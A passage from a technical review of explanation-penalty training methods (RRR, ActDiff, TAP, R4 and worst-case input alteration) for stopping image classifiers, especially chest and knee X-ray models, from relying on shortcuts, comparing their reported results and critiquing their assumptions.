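RRR's poor results are weak evidence against RRR. Viviano and colleagues searched penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 10 and selected 0.0001, the weakest option, for both shifted tasks. RRR's maps barely differed from the standard network's, and its lower AUC on the hospital shift may come from other settings, such as a learning rate about 13 times lower. In an appendix, they set the strength to 1. RRR's AUC was 0.59 with the hospital shift and 0.36 with the view shift, compared with 0.64 and 0.37 for standard training. A strength of 1 is far below the 1,000 that Ross and colleagues typically used, although the right value depends on the task.

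That appendix also shows how much the main results depend on a shifted validation set. When the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, no method beat chance on the view shift, and the standard network's validation AUC of 0.92 did not reveal this failure. GradMask still reached an AUC of 0.74 on the hospital shift. Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation data from a different environment, which does not require knowing what the shortcut is.

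Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between IoU and AUC across the individual X-ray runs. For the six averages in the table, the correlation is 0.40 under the hospital shift and −0.21 under the view shift. Six points are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation in either direction, so these averages show that IoU is an unreliable guide to AUC, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

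Without a shift, the masks brought no comparable benefit. GradMask raised IoU on the heart images from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. ActDiff lowered AUC on the same images to 0.63, and masked training lowered it on the pneumonia images from 0.76 to 0.50.

### Shortcuts inside the permitted region

Like the colour cast in the clothing experiment, the shortcuts in the X-rays may extend into the region the mask permits. The circle on the heart images leaves most of the chest visible, including any difference in contrast or sharpness between the two collections. Camera view also affects the whole image. When Viviano and colleagues averaged the X-rays for each class, the averages differed in the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. A network could therefore detect the view from inside the pneumonia boxes.

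Other chest X-ray shortcuts can also fall inside a lung mask. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse, and a lung mask would usually include the drain. *RoentMod* (2025) describes networks that use one finding as a sign of another because the two often occur together. Training on edited X-rays alongside the originals reduced this reliance and improved results on two outside datasets. A lung mask is better suited to hospital tokens, the markers visible on sample radiographs in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021).

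The heart results are consistent with a shortcut inside the circle, but do not prove it. ActDiff raised IoU to 0.62, but its AUC was still 0.20 below the standard network's result without a shift. An IoU of 0.62 means that 77 per cent of the selected pixels were inside the circle, so the network may also have used the area outside it. Viviano and colleagues did not swap the edges of X-rays between hospitals, which would measure how much the network used that area. They also did not train a network to identify the hospital from the circle alone, which would show whether the circle contains that information.

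### Masks that are too wide or too narrow

A related explanation is that the masks were coarse. Parmar, Saab and colleagues later tested part of this explanation in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022). They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs and tested them on four sets of X-rays from other hospitals or older patients. With masks drawn tightly around the abnormality, the average AUC was 0.696 for ActDiff and 0.751 for RRR, compared with 0.764 for standard training.

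The researchers suspected that the masks excluded useful evidence. An expert's recorded gaze covered most of the lung area, and a radiologist confirmed that the edges of the lungs mattered most. Enlarging the tight masks raised ActDiff's average to 0.717, and new masks covering the edges of both lungs raised it to 0.759. The gain therefore depended on which areas the masks added as well as on their size.

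ActDiff and RRR outperformed standard training only when Parmar and colleagues also increased the training and validation data from 1,170 to 8,540 images. Averaged over three runs each, ActDiff then scored 0.791, RRR 0.787 and standard training 0.775. These experiments show that a narrow mask can hurt accuracy at new hospitals, but they do not test whether the wide circle in the heart task allowed the model to use a shortcut. Parmar and colleagues also did not measure whether better maps were associated with better accuracy.

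### Filters that respond outside the mask

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the filters a network learns from features inside the mask may also respond to similar features outside it. A convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image, so a filter that detects the edge of a lung may also respond to the edge of a shoulder. This could explain why masked training produced poor maps. The masked training images contained no intact shoulders, so the networks could not have learned to associate shoulders with disease, but they were not trained to ignore shoulders either.

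The effect can be far more damaging than it was in the heart task. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, trained a network on X-rays with everything except the lungs erased. Its F1 score for distinguishing COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs fell from 0.645 on test images erased the same way to 0.217 on whole images. Viviano and colleagues' shuffled pixels may have prevented such a large drop on the heart images, because the network learned to cope with clutter outside the mask.

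### Unstable training

Chance differences between runs and the settings the search happened to find could also have weakened the link. Masked training's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.16 on the view shift, and Viviano and colleagues note that such variation suggests the training data did not determine a single solution.

ActDiff's result on the view shift is the most puzzling. When the researchers allowed much smaller penalties, the search chose a strength of about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71 instead of 0.68. They suspect that ActDiff has a strong effect even at tiny strengths because the pneumonia boxes are small. But cutting the penalty by a factor of more than a trillion made almost no difference, so something else probably caused much of the gain over standard training. One candidate is the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than the standard network's. The search for the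 standard network could have chosen a similar rate, but it had only 20 trials. ActDiff still shows that a network can have a high AUC and a poor map, but its result is weak evidence that the mask improved the network's behaviour.

The data therefore cannot fully separate these explanations. The link held in the crosses task, where the mask was exact and the shortcut lay outside it, which fits the first two explanations. But that task was also much simpler, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

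Viviano and colleagues limit their conclusion to small medical datasets with large shifts. They suggest that methods without masks might show a closer link between maps and accuracy. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2022) combines saliency-guided training with training on adversarial images and reports better accuracy on X-rays from outside the training distribution. That result covers only accuracy, so it doesn't test the suggested link.

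### Later evidence for and against the link

The strongest contrary result comes from Bassi and colleagues, who improved both explanation maps and accuracy. Their penalty uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and gives each pixel a share. The penalty lowers the shares of pixels outside the lungs. The training images for different diagnoses came from different sources, and the test images came from sources not used in training.

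| Training | COVID-19, external AUC | Tuberculosis, external AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| RRR | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| LRP penalty | 0.952 | 0.809 |

They also planted shapes outside the lungs that indicated the diagnosis. The LRP-trained network had an F1 score of 0.775 whether the shapes were correct, absent or misleading, while the standard network scored 0.775 with correct shapes, 0.434 with none and 0.195 with misleading ones. This is direct evidence that the explanation penalty removed reliance on the shapes. The choice of attribution method mattered, as a penalty on the gradient multiplied by the input gave scores of 0.542, 0.544 and 0.417 in the same three conditions.

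The chest X-ray tasks had more favourable conditions than the heart task because the masks followed the lungs and the sources probably differed a good deal outside them. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* had reported 4.7 per cent higher external accuracy when a first network isolated the lungs. A shortcut inside the lungs could still have survived the LRP penalty, and shapes planted in the background would not reveal it.

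Some recent work still treats the class activation map itself as evidence of robustness. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) train these maps to resemble lung masks. One of their measures of background sensitivity is the share of the map outside the mask, which their training directly lowers.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether a map concentrated on the chest indicates that a particular finding is correct. They used two networks trained without any explanation penalty and 25,554 X-rays from three sites. For the convolutional network, the probability that a correct positive finding had a more concentrated map than a false alarm was 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi, where 0.5 is uninformative.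 The network's confidence did better at all three sites, at 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

Combining concentration with confidence made error detection worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the combined detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were associated with fewer errors. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to differences in which diseases the network flagged at each site. They also note that a confident false alarm needs strong evidence for a disease, and this evidence usually lies inside the chest, as it does for a correct finding.

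## The gradient penalty compared with training on altered inputs

RRR leaves the patch on a lesion photograph unchanged and penalises the network's gradient there. Another approach changes the patch during training and trains the network to give the correct answer each time. The noise training of Singla and colleagues and the Sufficiency objective in the clothing experiment both work this way. Heo and colleagues developed three training losses from this idea and compared them with RRR on four datasets.

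### Random, worst-case and guaranteed changes

Let $\ell(x_n)$ be the label loss on image $x_n$, and let the mask $m_n$ be 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. The aim is to minimise

$$
\sum_n\Bigl[\ell(x_n)+\gamma\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell(x_n+m_n\odot\epsilon)\Bigr].
$$

The maximum is the loss under the most damaging change to the masked pixels, when each can move by up to κ. The weight γ balances this against the ordinary loss. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the three methods approximate it:

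- **Avg-Ex** replaces the maximum with an average over *J* copies of the image with random noise on the masked pixels, $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \ell(x_n+m_n\odot\epsilon_j)$. The noise has standard deviation σ.
- **PGD-Ex** looks for the worst change by projected gradient descent. It moves the masked pixels seven times in the direction that raises the loss, and brings back any pixel that leaves the permitted range. The added term is $\ell(x_n+m_n\odot\epsilon_n^*)$, where $\epsilon_n^*$ is the change it finds. A worse one may exist.
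- **IBP-Ex** uses interval bound propagation. Layer by layer, it computes a range for each unit that must contain the unit's value under every permitted change. The added term combines the lowest possible logit of the correct class, $\underline z_c$, with the highest possible logits of the other classes, $\overline z_j$:

$$
-\log\frac{e^{\underline z_{c}}}{e^{\underline z_{c}}+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{\overline z_j}} .
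$$

If the correct logit lies between 3 and 6 and the only other logit lies between −1 and 2, IBP-Ex uses 3 and 2, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. This often overstates the worst case because the method ignores dependencies between units. For example, if two units both equal a pixel value *s* between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts the second from twice the first, the result is *s*, but the computed range is −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Such errors grow with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers.

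Unlike a small gradient, a small worst-case loss limits reliance directly. If the loss is at most 0.1 for every permitted version of the patch, the correct class always has a probability of at least 0.905, so changing the patch can move that probability by at most 0.095. This holds even if the network is not smooth. Heo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Gaussian processes in their Theorem 2, although one step of the proof treats the contributions of different training points as if they all had the same sign. In their two-dimensional example, IBP-Ex produced a nearly vertical boundary without the weight decay that RRR needed.

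The guarantee covers only changes of up to κ. The earlier classifier's logit stays at 5 while the patch fades from full strength to 0.6, then drops to −5 by 0.4. With a κ of 0.3, every permitted version of the patch still gives a logit of 5, so training misses the shortcut, as RRR does. With a κ of 0.6, the patch can fade to 0.4, and the worst-case loss is about 5.

### A decoy that fills half the image

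In Heo and colleagues' version of Decoy-MNIST, one half of the image shows the digit and the other half shows a decoy whose colour reveals the label. In the test images, the decoy always indicates a wrong digit, so a network that used only the decoy would score zero. The groups are the ten digits, so worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the digit the network recognises least well. The table gives averages over three runs.

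| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| CDEP | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Avg-Ex | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| PGD-Ex and RRR | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| IBP-Ex and RRR | 96.9% | 95.0% |

RRR and IBP-Ex had almost the same worst-group accuracy, but the median size of the gradient on the decoy, measured on training images, was 0.0023 for RRR and 6.7 for IBP-Ex. Judged by the gradient alone, the RRR network would seem to depend on the decoy about 2,900 times less than the IBP-Ex network.

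The comparison is misleading because gradients depend on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the logit gradients by 1,000 and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Heo and colleagues therefore divided each image's gradient on the decoy by its gradient on the digit. The median ratio was 0.26 for RRR and 0.05 for IBP-Ex, which implies that the gradient on the digit was roughly 0.009 for RRR and 134 for IBP-Ex. RRR had shrunk the gradient on the digit as well as on the decoy. With a ratio of 0.26, a change in the decoy about four times as large as the difference between two digits could cancel the digit's effect.

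The ratio does not predict accuracy either. It is five times better for IBP-Ex, but the two networks' worst-group accuracies differ by 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Both measures cover only tiny changes to training images, whereas the test replaces the whole decoy.

A penalty on integrated gradients, a more elaborate attribution method, gave a worst-group accuracy of 17.6 per cent, far below RRR. RRR was sensitive to tuning. At several other penalty strengths between 5 and 1,000, its average accuracy was only 39 to 50 per cent, and the better result in the table may be partly due to weight decay, which Heo and colleagues also tuned.

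### Many irrelevant pixels

Heo and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows why random noise can fail when the irrelevant region is large. Suppose that a linear model has to predict a number *y* from *D* irrelevant features, each exactly equal to *y* in training, and one relevant feature that measures *y* with an error variance of 1/*K*. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to every irrelevant feature. The best weights are then

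$$
w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{(each)},\qquad w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K}.
$$

With *D* = 100 and *K* = 10, each irrelevant feature has a weight of only 0.009, but raising all 100 by one unit raises the prediction by 0.909, compared with 0.091 for the relevant feature. Averaging the 100 noisy features reduces the noise variance to 0.01, so their average is still ten times more precise than the relevant feature, whose error variance is 0.1.

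RRR has the same weakness in this model. With squared error, noise of variance σ² has the same average effect as a gradient penalty of strength σ², because both add σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. But a penalty can be much stronger than any realistic noise. A strength of 1,000 would reduce the irrelevant features' combined weight to about 0.01, whereas noise with a variance of 1,000 would far exceed the range of pixel values.

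The proposition does not cover PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex. A worst-case search can push all 100 features in the same direction, which moves the prediction by 0.909 for a range of one unit, while independent noise typically moves it by 0.09. According to Heo and colleagues, worst-case training had limited success on Decoy-MNIST because the maximisation is hard to solve when half of the image can vary.

This may be why combining the methods worked so well. Training on altered images covers large changes to the decoy and keeps the response to the digit strong, while RRR suppresses the remaining response to the decoy. Heo and colleagues report that the combined network had a small gradient on the decoy, both in absolute terms and relative to the digit. They also found that both parts were necessary, because worst-group accuracy with PGD-Ex and RRR together fell from 95.8 to 30.0 per cent when the range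 κ was cut from 3 to 0.1, and to 57.2 per cent when the penalty strength was cut from 1 to 0.0001.

### Skin lesions, leaves and photographs

On the skin-lesion data, Heo and colleagues reported accuracy separately for malignant lesions, benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one. The last column below averages the two groups that have no patch.

| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant | Average without patch |
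|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| RRR | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 98.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Avg-Ex | 97.8% | 62.3% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| PGD-Ex | 99.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5% | 68.4% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| IBP-Ex and RRR | 99.6% | 66.6% | 68.9% | 67.8% |
| PGD-Ex and RRR | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Among lesions without a patch, every method recognised more of the benign ones and missed more of the malignant ones than the standard network did. RRR gained 11.2 points on the benign lesions and lost 16.4 on the malignant ones. These changes could mean that the new networks relied less than the standard one on a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, or that training made them more likely to answer "benign" in general.

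Painting out the patches can distinguish between these explanations. When Heo and colleagues did this, accuracy on the benign lesions that originally had patches fell from 99.0 to 62.2 per cent for PGD-Ex, from 98.5 to 81.6 for IBP-Ex and from 99.6 to 82.5 for IBP-Ex with RRR. All three networks still relied on the patch, and adding RRR to IBP-Ex did not reduce the drop. The results varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, and the paper does not report this test for standard training or RRR alone.

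Altering the masked pixels can leave the shortcut in place on these data. Only benign images have patches, so the altered copies are all benign too. A patch covered in noise is still an odd ellipse beside the lesion, and the network can keep using it to predict that the lesion is benign. The alteration removes this clue only if it makes the patch look like skin.

In another experiment, networks had to separate healthy leaves from diseased ones, and the nutrient solution in the background was the shortcut. Accuracy on the worse class was 54.8 per cent with standard training, 68.2 with RRR, 78.5 with PGD-Ex and 80.1 with IBP-Ex and RRR combined. The test images had a plain average colour in place of the background, which probably favours networks trained with altered backgrounds.

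On six classes from Salient ImageNet, RRR raised relative core sensitivity (maximum 100) from 47.9 to 52.5 but lowered accuracy from 96.4 to 88.3 per cent. Combining PGD-Ex with RRR raised sensitivity to 65.0 and lowered accuracy only to 94.6 per cent.

### Penalising the gradient throughout a neighbourhood

A gradient penalty can also cover more than the original image. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient anywhere within a distance ε of it:

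$$
\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\bigl\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\|_2 .
$$

They call this R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". The steep part of a hidden ramp now adds to the loss if ε is large enough to reach it. As with PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, finding the true maximum is impractical, so R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 tries random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step, as PGD-Ex does. Cert-R4 uses intervals to compute an upper limit over all permitted changes.

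The formulas for the three versions do not quite match this loss. They measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the original image, whereas the loss penalises the gradient's size. A logit of 5*s* has the same gradient everywhere, so a penalty on change alone would be zero even for a network that depended entirely on the patch. The R4 networks did well on shifted test sets, so the training code probably penalises the gradient's size as well.

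Ghitu and colleagues argue that if the gradient on the masked pixels never exceeds δ within a distance *r* of an image, changing those pixels within that distance alters the output by at most δ*r*(1 + *r*/2). Their proof assumes that a small gradient implies a small Hessian, which is the table of rates at which the gradient itself changes. This is false. The slope of 0.001·sin(1000*s*) never exceeds 1, but it changes at a rate of up to 1,000. Fortunately, the proof does not need the Hessian. By the mean value inequality, an output whose slope never exceeds δ can change by at most δ per unit of distance, so

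$$
|f(x)-f(x')|\le \delta r .
$$

This limit is tighter than theirs, so their inequality is true despite the faulty step. With δ = 0.01 and *r* = 5, the simple limit is 0.05 and theirs is 0.175.

Only Cert-R4 gives a proven value for δ, and that value can be too large to be useful. The interval containing the gradient on the masked pixels had an average width of about 0.9 on Decoy-MNIST but 89 on the leaf images.

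The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations between runs.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4 ± 1.7% | 51.7 ± 3.1% | 52.5 ± 10.0% |
| RRR | 85.4 ± 5.9% | 63.0 ± 4.1% | 64.8 ± 20.6% |
| IBP-Ex and RRR | 88.1 ± 1.9% | 70.9 ± 2.1% | 76.0 ± 5.1% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4% | 78.2 ± 4.5% | 66.5 ± 29.2% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2% | 66.7 ± 1.9% | 79.2 ± 5.7% |
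| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4% | 71.5 ± 9.2% | 82.3 ± 1.1% |

All three versions averaged higher than RRR on every dataset, but the best version varied by dataset. The crude random search did better than the guaranteed limit on skin lesions but was extremely unstable on leaves.

R4 also works for text. Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They then inserted one of the two words at random in each test review. A standard BERT language model scored 50.0 per cent, no better than chance. The score rose to 71.4 per cent with RRR and to 86.8 per cent with Adv-R4, which swaps the marked words for others that might also mislead the model.

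An appendix raises doubts about how much of the benefit comes from the masks. When Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of Decoy-MNIST images that had masks, the accuracy of four methods, including RRR, did not change, even when no images had masks. But changing the strength of weight decay quickly made these methods worse. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay may do more than the penalty to control reliance on the shortcut, or may at least be necessary. Cert-R4, which they trained without weight decay on this dataset, failed only when it had no masks.

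### Signals that return in deeper layers

Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023), report one of the clearest cases of a network that passes a gradient penalty and still uses a shortcut. They trained networks to grade arthritis from 0 to 4 in 8,260 knee X-rays. Each grade had its own three-letter tag in the images, and they shuffled the tags for the second test. The table gives results for VGG-16. The first two columns show the percentage of the tag's pixels that ranked in the top quarter of the image by gradient or by activation. A random ranking would give 25 per cent. The error is the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one.

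| Training | Tag pixels, top gradients | Tag pixels, top activations in a late layer | Error, original tags | Error, shuffled tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without tags | 1% | 2% | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Standard | 66% | 100% | 0.000 | 1.587 |
| RRR | 2% | 100% | 0.275 | 1.167 |
| TAP | 7% | 6% | 0.399 | 0.587 |

RRR almost removed the tag from the gradient map, but shuffling the tags raised the error from 0.275 to 1.167, which shows that the network still used them. The tag was also still prominent in the late layer's activations. High activation alone doesn't prove reliance, because even the network trained without tags responded strongly to them in its earlier layers.

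TAP, the targeted activation penalty, acts on those internal responses. A convolutional layer preserves the layout of the image, so one can shrink the mask to the layer's size and apply it there. If $A^l_{ij}$ is the total activation of layer *l* at position (*i*, *j*) and $M^l_{ij}$ is the shrunken mask, the penalty is

$$
\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i,j}M^l_{ij}A^l_{ij},
$$

where *L* is the number of penalised layers. Zhang and colleagues used four or five layers in their large networks. They prove that switching off all the ReLU units that cover a pixel also makes that layer's gradient on the pixel zero.

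Zero activation is a stronger condition than zero gradient, because two tags with zero gradients can still produce different outputs. If the units over the tag are off for every tag in the training data, the next layer receives the same input from that region whichever tag is present, so swapping tags cannot affect the prediction through those units. In practice, however, the activations do not all reach zero. A network can also lower the activation penalty without changing any prediction, by halving a layer's activations and doubling the next layer's weights.

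RRR also failed on the knee X-rays with the other two networks. It did better on chest X-rays with tags for pneumonia, succeeding with VGG-16 and mostly with ResNet-18. With DenseNet-121, however, the F1 score fell from 0.994 to 0.429 when Zhang and colleagues swapped the tags. Their search had set the penalty strength for that network to one ten-millionth, so the penalty had almost no effect.

The version of RRR used may also have contributed to its failures. Zhang and colleagues' formula sums the network's outputs instead of its log-probabilities. If the outputs are logits, a tag that raises one grade's logit by 4 and lowers the other four by 1 each is not penalized, because these changes sum to zero.

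TAP's effect depends on which layers it penalises. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that no single layer is responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers usually help encode the shortcut feature, and later ones lose information about the relevant features. This supports penalising several layers, but TAP acts only on the shortcut and does not directly preserve the relevant features.

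TAP also needed reasonably accurate masks on the X-rays. Zhang and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a small set of clean images, equal to 1 per cent of the training data, and marked the pixels with the lowest gradients in its maps as irrelevant. With these masks, DenseNet-121's F1 score on chest X-rays fell from 0.952 to 0.935 when the tags were swapped, compared with a fall from 0.994 to 0.302 with random masks.

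### Three versions of Decoy-MNIST

Researchers have reached different conclusions about RRR partly because they tested it on different datasets that share the same name. The table gives average accuracy on shifted test sets.

| | Heo and colleagues | Ghitu and colleagues | Friedrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Half of the image | Small patch in a random corner | 4 by 4 square in a random corner |
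| In the test images | Always indicates a wrong digit | Random | Random |
| Network | Fully connected | Fully connected | Convolutional |
| Standard training | 15.1% | 63.9% | 78.9% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 92.2% | 98.8% |
| Best method in the study | 96.9% | 97.0% | 99.1% |

RRR closed about 70 per cent of the gap between standard training and the best method in the first study, 86 per cent in the second and 99 per cent in the third. Zhang and colleagues also used 4 by 4 squares in a fourth study, where RRR raised accuracy from 81.9 to 98.7 per cent, the same as training without squares. Heo and colleagues say they made their version harder because all the methods did equally well on the original.

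The position of the shortcut probably matters most. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the corners contain nothing useful. A fully connected network can set its weights on the corner pixels to zero, which removes both the gradient and the reliance on the shortcut without reducing accuracy. In Heo and colleagues' version, the digit and the decoy randomly swap sides, so each pixel belongs to the digit in some images and to the decoy in others. The network has to respond to a pixel in one arrangement and ignore it in the other. That requires a nonlinear response, whose gradient can be small at the training images even though the decoy still affects predictions.

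The size of the shortcut also matters, because the sum of squared gradients is smaller when the same effect is spread over more pixels. A shortcut that fills half of a 28 by 28 image covers 392 pixels, so the penalty would be about 25 times smaller than for a 4 by 4 square.

Ross and colleagues restored a fully connected network to about 96 per cent accuracy with corner squares, so the lower figure of 92.2 per cent in the R4 study probably reflects tuning more than a limit of the penalty. Some of Cert-R4's advantage over RRR on this dataset may therefore also be due to tuning.

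Corner squares are also easy enough that a penalty can help for reasons unrelated to the mask. In Zhang and colleagues' version, TAP reached 96.1 per cent with random masks, 97.9 with correct masks and 81.9 without a penalty. Friedrich and colleagues tried masks that marked an arbitrary rectangle containing neither the digit nor the square. CDEP gained 17.8 points with these masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so little of its improvement depended on marking the square. RRR gained 3.3 points with the arbitrary masks and 19.9 with correct ones, so most of its improvement did depend on marking the square.

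These results suggest that RRR works best when the shortcut is small and away from relevant evidence. But this may not be enough, because RRR failed with three deep networks on the knee X-rays, where the tags were small and in the corners.

### Training time, network size and masks

The methods differ a good deal in computing time. On the skin-lesion data, Heo and colleagues found that RRR took 2.3 times as long as standard training, IBP-Ex 2.2 times, PGD-Ex 4.9 times, and PGD-Ex with RRR 7.0 times. RRR is slow because training has to differentiate a gradient. TAP avoids this by using activations the network already computes. With ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues processed 38.5 batches per second in standard training, 36.7 with TAP, and 12.5 with RRR. Tuning a larger network on the knee X-rays took 4 hours of GPU time for TAP and 50 for RRR.

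Methods that use intervals have trouble with large networks. Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, and they did not report its results for ResNet-18 or BERT. TAP applies only to convolutional networks because it needs each position in a layer to correspond to a position in the image.

All these methods also depend on where the mask lies. In Ghitu and colleagues' tests of R4, masks that were too large did the most harm because they covered part of the relevant region, while masks that were too small had little effect. Moving a mask away from the shortcut also lowered accuracy.

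*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) removes irrelevant regions from the input to large pretrained models that control robots. The model cannot use the removed regions, but this approach needs a mask for every new image as well as for the training data.

Attribution can also help choose which parts of an image to change. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a method that finds small regions whose removal changes a model's decision and uses them to build altered training images. The attribution then only has to find the right region, and training does not directly reward the model for lowering the attribution score.

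## Whether attributions can serve as a training target

An explanation penalty asks more of attributions than a method that only uses them to choose which regions of an image to alter. A low penalty means low reliance if four premises hold:

1. Before any penalty, the attribution on a feature rises and falls with the model's reliance on it.
2. This is still true after training has lowered the attribution.
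3. Low attributions on the training examples carry over to new inputs.
4. The mask covers the shortcut.

A penalty can also help when one of these assumptions is false. For example, random importance scores raised accuracy on questions about pictures as much as human ones did. Such a gain is not evidence for the attributions, because something else produced it.

### When the premises hold

In models trained without an explanation penalty, attributions track reliance only for some methods and shortcuts. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, saliency maps usually highlighted a hospital tag that a model used but missed a blurred background. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a way to check a method in advance, using classifiers trained on data with a planted shortcut at four rates, starting from zero. As the rate rose, the classifiers relied less on the real content of the images, so attributions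 to that content should have fallen. For the paper's own method, which scores concepts instead of pixels, the correlation between attribution and accuracy without the shortcut was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. None of the three versions of a competing method, PCBM, tracked reliance dependably on both datasets.

A model trained to lower its attribution score on a shortcut sometimes keeps relying on that shortcut. On clothing images with grey squares, RRR lowered the gradient score to zero and restored accuracy, so the low score correctly reflected that the network had stopped relying on the squares. On knee X-rays, RRR almost removed the tags from the gradient map, but the network kept using them.

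Pukdee and colleagues' bound shows that low explanation penalties in training carry over to new examples from the same distribution. They do not always carry over to images with an altered shortcut, though the difference between the two cases shrinks if the network is smooth enough or the penalty covers a wide enough neighbourhood of each image.

The mask premise fails completely when the shortcut lies inside the region the mask permits, as the colour cast did in the clothing experiment. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) points out that RRR and similar methods need the shortcut to be an explicit input to the model. A system that marks recordings of spoken English might, for instance, infer the length of an answer even though no single input contains it. People may also be unable to see what to mask. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space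 via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in which people see no sign of it.

A mask that covers one shortcut may miss others. Ghitu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that reducing a model's reliance on some shortcuts can make it rely more on the rest.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Dembinsky and colleagues apply it to their clothing experiment, where agreement between the attribution map and the mask improved much more than the model's behaviour did. Two different problems can produce that pattern.

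One problem with using an attribution score as a training target is that the score is imprecise even before training against it. Suppose that, among unpenalised networks, the attribution on a patch equals the network's reliance on that patch plus an independent random error, and that the reliance and the error have the same variance. A researcher who picks the network with the lowest attribution should then expect only half of the apparent improvement to be real.

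Penalising an attribution score during training can make it a worse measure of how much a network relies on a shortcut feature. Training can find changes that lower the score without reducing the reliance, which ordinary training has no pressure to produce. If it does, the relationship between score and reliance in ordinary networks no longer applies to the penalised one.

In the knee X-ray experiments of Zhang, Williams and Toni, 66 per cent of the tag's pixels had gradients in the top quarter in the standard network, and shuffling the tags raised its error by 1.587. In the network trained without tags, the figures were 1 per cent and zero. If the relationship between the two measures were linear, a network with 2 per cent would see its error rise by about 0.02. The RRR network had 2 per cent, but its error rose by 0.892. Two networks can't establish that the relationship is linear, and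 it may well be curved, but imprecision alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Optimising the explanation loss further can also make a model perform worse on new data. Ferreira and colleagues trained the top-layer attention of their text classifier to match the words people had marked. With the usual training, the match reached 78.6, and the F1 score on film reviews from another source was 93.1. When they forced the explanation loss close to its minimum, the match rose to 87.6, but F1 fell to 90.6, slightly below the 91.0 of a model trained without the loss. The fall is about 1.8 standard errors over 15 runs, so it is only suggestive. Even before training, top-layer attention was an incomplete explanation because it leaves out the lower layers.

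A score can also fall because the whole network has become less sensitive. For the skin-lesion networks, Ghitu and colleagues calculated how widely the gradient could vary under limited changes to the masked pixels. For RRR, the average width was almost as small on the rest of the image (0.002) as on the patches (0.0017). The corresponding widths for Rand-R4 were 1.6 and 1.4. RRR had lower worst-group accuracy than Rand-R4, even though its gradients varied far less.

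An experiment could separate imprecision from damage done by optimisation:

1. Train many networks without a penalty, varying how often the shortcut matches the label. Include some for which it is uninformative.
2. Measure each network's attribution on the shortcut, as a share of the total, and its reliance, by swapping one version of the shortcut for another.
3. Fit a curve that predicts reliance from attribution.
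4. Train networks with the penalty at several strengths, and compare their reliance with the curve.

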